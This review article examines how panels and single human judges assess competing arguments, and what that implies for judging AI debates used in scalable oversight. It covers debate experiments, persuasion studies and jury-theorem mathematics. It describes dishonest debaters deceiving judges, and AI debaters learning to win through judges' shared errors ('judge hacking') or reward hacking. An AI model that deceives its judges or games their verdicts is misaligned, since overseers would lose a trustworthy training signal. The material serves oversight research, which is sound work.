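# How groups and individuals differ in judging competing arguments, and what this means for human judges of AI debates

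## What is compared: one judge, several separate judges, and judges who talk

In group judgement, two or more people reach a verdict on a question that each could have answered alone, as in juries, appeal courts and grant panels. People in such groups often reach different verdicts, with different confidence, from people who weigh the same arguments alone. Some of the difference comes from combining votes, since several votes can outweigh one person's mistake. The rest arises because group members see which side the others favour, leave some of the work to them, and talk.

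Research on how groups and individuals judge arguments has a new use in AI safety. Researchers there face the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot efficiently check themselves. One proposal is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge is usually one person. A panel (two or more judges who vote on the same debate, or discuss it) might or might not judge more reliably.

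### A debate about supersonic airliners

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to judge debates on little-known points of science and technology. One debate was between two statements about US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back a market that already existed. The second was that the government paid for exploratory research, then turned to other things after concluding that commercial supersonic flight was not viable. The researchers count the first as true. The second appeals most to people who wrongly believe that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

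Before reading any argument, the judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Then two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debate for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Each has an assigned side and may not concede. They write simultaneously, so neither can answer the other's latest point until the next round.

In the first round, the debater for the ban cites Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered commercial service in 1976. The debater also cites a 1973 US prohibition, prompted by sonic booms, that kept Concorde off routes across the continent. The other debater describes research programmes that came to nothing and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge, who is not allowed to look anything up, reads all three rounds, then picks again and gives a new confidence.

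The item also shows how hard it is to write such questions. According to the first debater's own dates, the ban came three years before Concorde's commercial service began, so "existing market" is only loosely accurate, and a judge who notices this might have a good reason to mark down the true side. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no domain expert checked the statements.

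### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The procedure comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In their version:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer (the two may give the same one).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

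In this version, an agent chooses what to argue for, so nothing forces it to lie. Experimenters such as Carro and colleagues assign the sides to learn what happens when one debater is wrong.

In training, the model debates itself many times, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of argument that won more likely, much as programs have learned Go through self-play. The judge's verdict is the only stand-in for truth in this process. Because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict them and letting that model judge most of the debates. If human judges regularly make the same mistake, the second model can learn to make it too, and the debaters can then learn the arguments it rewards. Occasional, unrelated mistakes matter much less because they do not all reward the same bad argument.

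The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may have known nothing about passports, now has to settle only that last point. The debate has followed one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and if both sides chose their best moves, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

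A comparison with complexity theory makes the idea exact. Replace the person with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input) and that outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. Without debaters, *H* can only compute *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. With one statement from each debater, Alice wins if she has some statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever Bob replies:

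∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further turn adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, there is a judge *H* of this kind for which best play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, continues the theoretical search for debate formats that guarantee correct human judgements for the widest possible class of problems.

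But people, unlike *H*, make mistakes when applying the rule. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The first remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, so panels have been part of the proposal from the start.

Studies also differ in what the judge must decide. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward the agent who said the most useful true thing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train models with an AI judge. In one of their protocols, they tell that judge to decide only whether the first debater's original answer is correct, and to ignore persuasive language. Carro and colleagues ask which statement is correct. People may well split differently when they vote on who argued better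 than when they vote on who is right, so findings about the first task may not apply to the second.

Two other procedures are easy to confuse with AI debate. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some researchers also use "debate" for AI models that take turns discussing a question and then take a majority vote, which is closer to what a jury does. In AI debate, the debaters argue and the judges, if there are several, deliberate.

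### Five ways to get a verdict

If three people are willing to judge the supersonic debate, the simplest option is to use one of them. Earlier experiments on AI debate used a single judge for each debate.

With independent voting, all three judges read the debate, none knows what the others think, and the organiser counts the votes. The count can be a simple majority or confidence-weighted, meaning that each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. The two methods can give different verdicts. If two judges choose the research statement with confidences of 40 and 30, and the third chooses the ban with a confidence of 90, the research statement wins the majority vote by two to one, but the ban wins the weighted vote by 90 to 70.

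In another arrangement, each judge learns how the others voted, or hears an audience laugh or applaud, but nobody offers a reason. Any change of mind then comes from knowing where other people stand. Carro and colleagues did not test this, because their voters could not see one another's votes. This influence matters here because people who talk a case through always find out who is outnumbered, as well as hearing arguments.

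When judges deliberate, they also exchange arguments. Carro and colleagues put people who had already judged a debate into text chat rooms of two to four for three to ten minutes. A coordinator posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part. Afterwards each person gave a separate final verdict, and they did not have to agree.

Judges who must deliberate to consensus don't have that freedom, and neither do jurors under a unanimity rule. Anyone in the minority has to persuade the others, give way, or block the verdict. Carro and colleagues tested deliberation to consensus only with AI judges, and they scored a panel that failed to agree as wrong.

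These settings do not all produce the same kind of result. A vote or a consensus yields one verdict per group, while deliberation without a requirement to agree yields one per person, and Carro and colleagues score each accordingly. The resulting percentages can therefore mean different things. If exactly two people in every group of three end up right, the individual score is 67%, but a majority vote would be right in every group.

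### Why a single person is not a sufficient comparison

Say that a lone judge is right 60% of the time. Three such judges who vote separately, and whose errors are unrelated, give a correct majority with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If three people discuss the case for ten minutes and their joint verdict is right 65% of the time, they do better than one person but practically no better than three people who judge separately. If the discussing groups were right only 62% of the time, they would still beat the lone judge, but discussion would have made them less accurate than the three separate judges.

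An AI developer needs the comparison with one judge to decide whether to pay for a panel at all, and the comparison with an equal number of separate judges to decide whether to let the panel's members talk.

The second comparison does not always need new participants. Carro and colleagues took people who had separately judged the same debate, put them into groups of three on paper, and applied both counting rules to the votes they had cast before any discussion. (Psychologists call these nominal groups.) Another method is to record each member's vote just before the discussion and again after it, so that each person serves as their own comparison. But people who deliberate also spend longer on the case and answer it a second time, and a lone judge given ten more minutes and a second chance might change their mind too. The cleanest control would give separate judges the same extra time.

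### Accuracy, confidence and attitude

Studies of group judgement measure at least three outcomes, and treating a change in one as a change in another causes much confusion.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answer. On a two-answer question, blind guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can stay the same even when many judges change their minds, for example if 20 out of 100 switch from wrong to right after a debate and another 20 switch from right to wrong. For this reason, Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people who began with the true general belief and people who began with the false one, and counted the switches in each direction.

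Confidence is how sure a judge claims to be. It is useful to an overseer only if surer judges are more often right. A confidence score is not necessarily a probability. On the scale that Carro and colleagues used, 0 means "not at all confident", so a judge who reports 40 is not claiming to be right 40% of the time, which would be worse than tossing a coin. Confidence can also rise when accuracy does not, as it did when their participants discussed a debate.

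The third outcome is position on an attitude scale, say from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Four people at +1, +1, +2 and +2 have an average of 1.5. If each moves up one point after a discussion, the average becomes 2.5. Nobody has changed sides, so a vote would come out the same, and we can't tell from the shift alone whether the group has moved towards the truth. Much of the older research on discussion measured this kind of shift, often on matters of taste, risk or policy that have no right answer.

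To show that one way of judging is better than another, researchers must measure accuracy, which they can do only when the right answer is known independently. Carro and colleagues chose factual questions for this reason. A debate on a subjective question might well change people's beliefs, but the change would not show that they had judged better, or that their verdicts would be a better signal for training honest models. This is a problem for AI debate, which is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if developers had another source of truth, they would train on it directly, but without one they cannot tell whether a debate reached the right answer. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, in the hope that the results will carry over to questions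 nobody can check.

### Where the question came from

Irving and Askell also did the most to make the panel a research question. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge strong enough to follow good arguments and drop a bias once someone points it out would reach answers they could not have found alone, while a weak judge would reward debaters for appealing to the judge's prejudices. If so, debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They offered this threshold only as an intuition, and did not know whether ordinary people are above it.

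"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" aims to simulate debates between two AIs with one human judge. It focuses mainly on aligning AI with one individual's values, because that is hard enough already and not because the group case is unimportant. That choice concerns whose values an AI system should follow, which is separate from how many people should judge a debate. The paper also raises the question of whether teams would judge better if individuals turn out to be insufficient. It mentions majority votes, group discussion, peer review after the fact, and the Delphi technique, in which forecasters revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing a summary of what the others think. It warns that voting can amplify weakly bad judgements as well as weakly good ones.

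The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since put similar questions on its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* considers how developers train a model on preferences about its outputs from one or more human raters who are less expert than the model. AISI asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' responses, or let raters discuss their preferences before they assign a rating. It treats these as design questions about which arrangement of human judges, given their biases and limited attention, produces the least systematic error.

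## How one person judges two opposing cases

A panel improves on a single judge only if it corrects mistakes that single judges make. Some of these mistakes are lapses, such as missing the sentence that settles the case. Others occur because people often have a view on the conclusion before they read the argument.

### What the judge already believes

In a classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies, one that seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder and one that seemed to show that it does not. Both groups thought the study that supported their own view was better conducted and more convincing. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means holding evidence to a stricter standard when it supports an unwelcome conclusion. The students also reported holding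 their original views more strongly afterwards, although they had all read the same mixed evidence.

That last finding is less reliable because it rests on the students' own reports of how far their views had moved. Guess and Coppock looked for the same backlash in three large survey experiments published in 2020, including one on capital punishment, and did not find it. People on both sides tended to move towards whatever evidence they read. So a judge who marks an unwelcome argument harshly may still learn something from it.

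Deans-Browne and Singmann (*Cognition*, 2026) find that when people rate everyday arguments, their prior belief in the conclusion affects their ratings more than the quality of the argument does. In a debate, a judge like that would often rule for whichever debater was assigned the side she already favoured.

A judge can reasonably let a prior belief affect her verdict. Suppose she has good reasons to think that answer A is 80% likely to be right, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then reads a debate that favours B by 3 to 1, meaning that a debate like this one is three times as likely if B is right as if A is. Dividing 4 by 3 gives new odds of 4 to 3 for A, or 57%, so she should still vote for A even though B's side argued better.

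She would be mistaken to count her belief twice by also marking B's arguments down because she disbelieves B. If she therefore treats the debate as favouring B by only 1.5 to 1, she ends up 73% sure of A. In practice, fair suspicion is hard to distinguish from double counting, because a speaker who asserts something improbable is more likely to be unreliable.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

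The first experiments with human judges of debates mostly avoided the influence of prior beliefs by using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Judges have no prior opinion about what happened in an obscure story, and a judge who has not read it is in a position similar to that of a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do.

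Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to argue for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The two sides did not reply to each other. The 194 crowd workers who judged the arguments had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer. They had the whole story on the screen but no time to read it.

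The extracts helped these judges, but adding the arguments brought no further gain. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the extracts, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

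Perhaps the arguments failed because nobody rebutted them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a rebuttal to each argument. This time the judges were 16 people, the better-performing half of a pilot group, and they had five minutes for each judgement. They could also abstain, and under the simpler of two payment schemes it paid to answer whenever they were at least 60% sure. Without arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. These results show no sign that debate helped. The difference is not statistically significant, but a study with 16 judges could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

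Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several things at once and got a different result. Only the debaters could read the story, not the judges. The debaters were people, most of them from the New York University debate team. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

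The researchers scored a judge by the formula

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving the second term aside, a judge who sits on the fence at 50% scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer 90% scores −0.15, and one who gives it only 5% scores −4.3. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive, and judges do best on average by reporting what they really think.

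Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between human speakers, compared with 74% of 96 consultancy sessions (p = 0.04). In consultancy, a single human speaker argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancy sessions, with no detectable difference.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also a weak debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. We can infer little from these results about the AI models of 2026, which argue far better on either side.

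Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the story from judges but used stronger debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. There were three rounds with at most 150 words per argument, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

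Khan and colleagues found that judges who read a finished transcript were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters between rounds. This matters for a panel because several people can read one transcript but cannot easily all question the debaters in the same debate. A panel could also take account of confidence, which helped indicate whether a verdict was right. Among judges who read finished transcripts, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

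The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were, if anything, underconfident. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judges who said they were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' 88% overall accuracy also comes from an unusual group of judges. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based partly on how far they agreed with one another and partly on how well they explained their verdicts.

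### Why it matters what the judge cannot see

Debate failed in the 2022 experiment and worked by 2024. Better debaters may explain part of that change, but the experiments also differed in what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues showed the judge the story, while Michael, Khan and their colleagues withheld it.

When judges can't see the story, debaters both find the relevant passages and reason about them. A judge who doesn't know the story gains a great deal from the passages, even if the reasoning is worthless. In the 2022 experiments, some judges saw the extracts without the arguments, and the extracts accounted for all of the measured benefit. Neither of the later experiments included judges who saw only the quotations, so the gap between 60% and 88% is the combined effect of evidence and argument.

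An opponent still contributes more than extra quotations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more text per round than human debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer. Judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates, but the debate judges were right more often. The opponent showed them the passage that the other speaker would rather have left out. The researchers found that in 52% of the cases where judges of human consultancies went wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

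All of this depends on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without a tool to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and the judge could not detect it. A dispute over what a document contains, or what a program printed, may come with a record that the judge can check quotations against. Many scientific and political disputes have no such record, or have one too large for a few quotations to settle the matter.

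Debaters can also have an advantage in ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave AI judges programming and logic problems with no hidden information. One model proposed an answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The judge's verdicts were better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. The study had only five pairings and no human judges, so this is only a hypothesis about people. It suggests that a debate over evidence everyone can see will help only if the debaters notice things the judge would miss and the judge then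 checks them.

### Judges who arrive with an opinion

Michael and colleagues' debates were a poor test of prejudice because they were about stories the judges had not read. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, and the researchers say they did not test debate against strong existing views.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, to judge whether 121 specific claims were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the judge could question them, or a single copy acted as consultant. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and the judges depended on which parts of those sources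 the AI systems reported. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate or consultation.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Those figures are the differences between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy, and the smaller one is not statistically significant. Compared with where the judges started, debate improved accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 6.9 and 7.0 points. The groups' results differed under consultancy, which left mainstream judges less accurate than before.

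The table also shows that the two camps were almost equally accurate at the start. Someone who rightly believes that masks work can still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. So a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they would judge a particular claim correctly, and the experiment is a weaker test of entrenched error than its design suggests.

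A judge's confidence in the particular answer is more revealing. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those with strong confidence. Single human judges also became more accurate after a debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, even after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and did worse after consultancy.

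### One persuasive speaker, or two

The consultancy sessions also show how much a single speaker can sway a judge. When the consultant was right, judges agreed with it 62% of the time before hearing it and 84% after. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 39% to 63%. These figures are calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues publish. Agreement rose by more than 20 points in both cases, and whether the consultant was right made no visible difference to the size of the increase.

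GPT-4o is far from the most persuasive speaker now available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a member of the public rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them a further 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more on average,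 and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human writing speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the speaker had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

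These numbers do not carry straight over to AI debate. The policy questions had no right answer, so a shift of 13 points measures a change in attitude, not accuracy. More importantly, no opponent replied to the arguments. In a debate with word limits, both sides can make about the same number of claims, so volume gives neither an advantage. Each side also gains by exposing the other's false claims, including those a listener would have let pass.

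Khan and colleagues found evidence that the opponent makes this kind of difference, though their judge was an AI model. The judge's accuracy fell as they made consultants more persuasive but rose as they made debaters more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuasive effect of the AI models fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is mildly reassuring for someone worried about elections, but it doesn't help a developer who trains a model on judges' verdicts, because each verdict goes into the training data on the day the judge gives it.

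Presentation can still sway judges when they hear an opposing case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found with 369 human judges that presentation unrelated to correctness shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

### The mistakes left for a group to correct

Michael and colleagues reviewed all of the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded one or more faults in each. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. More judges would help little with this fault, since none of them could have seen the missing passage, but they seem more likely to help with the others.

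Many of the wrong verdicts came from slips. In 38% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 17% the judge had misread the question. Another person reading the same debate might well not make the same mistake. Skill also mattered, as the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them.

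Prior belief is harder to deal with. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition, even though the debates were about stories on which the judges had no settled opinion. Where people do hold opinions, the figures from Rahman and colleagues suggest that those who are sure of a wrong answer usually keep it. A second judge helps if she doesn't share the belief, but if she does, she is likely to make the same mistake just as confidently.

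Judges on a panel also all read the same words, so a way of arguing that appeals to most people will appeal to most of the panel. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the wrong verdicts partly to superficial features of how a debater behaved, and 8% to rhetoric and style. These are small numbers from a small sample, and the debaters were students with no systematic way to learn what sways a judge. An AI system in training gets that information from each verdict, and may learn to win through judges' errors (judge hacking).

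## Counting separate votes: when more judges cancel errors and when they do not

If three people judge the same debate, two of them will rarely make the same slip, so a majority vote should correct most slips. It corrects far fewer of the mistakes that judges share.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state his result with five assumptions:

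1. The judges' votes are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.
2. Every judge has the same probability *p* of being right.
3. A simple majority decides.
4. There are two answers, and exactly one is correct.
5. Before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely to be correct.

For an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

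*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* judges are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick those *k* judges out of *n*.

| Number of judges | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |

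When judges vote separately and each is right with probability *p*, the probability *P* that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the panel grows if *p* is above one half, and falls towards 0 if *p* is below it. With 11 judges, the majority is right about three times out of four when *p* is 0.6, and wrong about as often when *p* is 0.4.

The second column can apply even to sensible adults, because *p* depends on the question as well as the person. Someone who is right in 60% of debates overall may be right in only 40% of those that touch on a popular misconception. Adding judges would then make the panel less accurate on those debates.

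The theorem also shows how far to trust a particular vote. If its assumptions hold, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of the margin in votes. With *p* = 0.6, a two-to-one vote gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, the same as asking one person. A three-to-nil vote gives 3.4 to 1, or 77%. A developer might therefore want to train only on verdicts with a large margin.

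Taking a majority vote can give a more accurate answer than relying on one person. The political scientist Miller treated the questions in multiple-choice tests as elections, and the majority answer was clearly more accurate than the average individual's.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that real panels are least likely to meet. We can measure how far a panel departs from it by scoring each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one on every question, and taking the correlation *r* between two judges' scores. If two judges are each wrong on 40% of questions, they will both be wrong on 16% of questions when their errors are unrelated, and on 20.8% when *r* is 0.2.

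Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that a majority can still beat a single judge when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much the correlation costs. The effective number of judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The share of a panel that votes wrongly varies from question to question. With independent judges, the variance of this share is inversely proportional to *n*. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose vote share would vary by the same amount.

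With *r* = 0.2, 12 judges are equivalent to 12/3.2 = 3.75 independent judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the majority of 12 independent judges would be right about 75% of the time. The 12 correlated judges should do about as well as three to five independent judges, who would be right 65% to 68% of the time.

Recruiting more people soon stops helping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), on panels of AI judges, derives a ceiling of 1/*r* for the effective number, so at *r* = 0.2 a thousand judges count as no more than five independent ones. The ceiling is exact for the variance but only approximate for accuracy. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reaches the same 1/*r* for majority votes, but by applying the central limit theorem where its usual conditions fail. Kaniovski (2008) proves that enlarging a correlated jury can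 lower its accuracy up to a certain size and start to help only beyond that size.

The most detailed measurements come from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

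Kohli's result also undermines the case for training only on lopsided votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

People seem to do better. From ten sampled human labels per item, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people across three sets of questions. But the comparison is flawed because the right answer in these data is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. A shared error, meaning a mistake that many judges make for the same reason, therefore counts as correct once most annotators make it. The estimate leaves out these errors, which a larger human panel would not cancel.

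### One transcript, many readers

Judges can make the same mistakes without meeting. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not make the votes independent, because the voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts, or sat in the same hot room.

People who judge an AI debate from the same transcript share all their evidence about the debate. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) assumes that the truth affects jurors only through a body of evidence they all see. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal verdict, which is the one a perfect reader of that evidence would give. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach that verdict, but even a perfect reader can be wrong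 when the evidence is misleading. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding jurors only makes a conviction more certain.

Say that 20% of debate transcripts are misleading in this sense, and that each judge reads a transcript as the perfect reader would two times out of three. A lone judge is then right 60% of the time:

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

Three such judges are right 64% of the time and 11 are right 73% of the time, slightly below Condorcet's figures for the same individual accuracy. As more judges are added, Condorcet's panel approaches 100% accuracy, while this one can never pass 80%.

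A transcript can mislead even a perfect reader if the honest debater leaves out the decisive passage, as happened in some of Michael and colleagues' debates. Adding readers of the same transcript can't fix this, but another transcript might include the passage. Dietrich and List contrast their jury with one in which each juror has an independent piece of evidence, where Condorcet's conclusion holds. A developer could approximate this by running the debate several times and giving each judge a different transcript. The transcripts wouldn't be fully independent, because the same model would write them all and might miss the same passage each time.

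### Whether a more varied panel helps

Judges differ in how they read even the same transcript. *Jury Theorems* treats diversity as a source of independence, since people who know different things and reason in different ways should go wrong on different questions. Lowering *r* in this way could help more than adding judges. With 12 judges and *r* = 0.2, the effective number is 3.75. Doubling the panel to 24 raises it only to 4.3, while keeping 12 judges and halving *r* to 0.1 raises it to 5.7.

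It is less clear how to choose people so that *r* falls. Here too the available measurements are of AI judges, and they conflict. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which suggests choosing judges from different families. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

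Kohli found a much smaller difference, with a correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard items. So judges with different origins can still make the same errors, and perhaps this is also true of people chosen for their jobs or nationalities.

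For human panels, it would be safer to measure *r* directly on practice debates with known answers. For example, Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and sceptical judges had similar average accuracy, so a panel that mixed them would lose no skill. But mixing them would make the votes more independent only if the two groups misjudged different claims, and average accuracy does not show whether they did.

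### Weighting the votes

A simple majority gives the best judge and the worst judge one vote each. If the judges are independent and their accuracies are known, the most accurate rule gives each a weight of

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A judge who is right half of the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example of five reviewers with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weights are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The last reviewer outweighs the other four together, so the best rule is to follow her judgment alone. That rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority of the five.

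It is hard to identify the best judge without an answer key. Grofman and colleagues describe a partial solution. If Condorcet's assumptions hold except that judges differ in skill, the more accurate judges agree with the majority more often, so one can estimate skill from agreement alone. But if the majority agrees because its members share an error, this method gives the most weight to the people who make that error.

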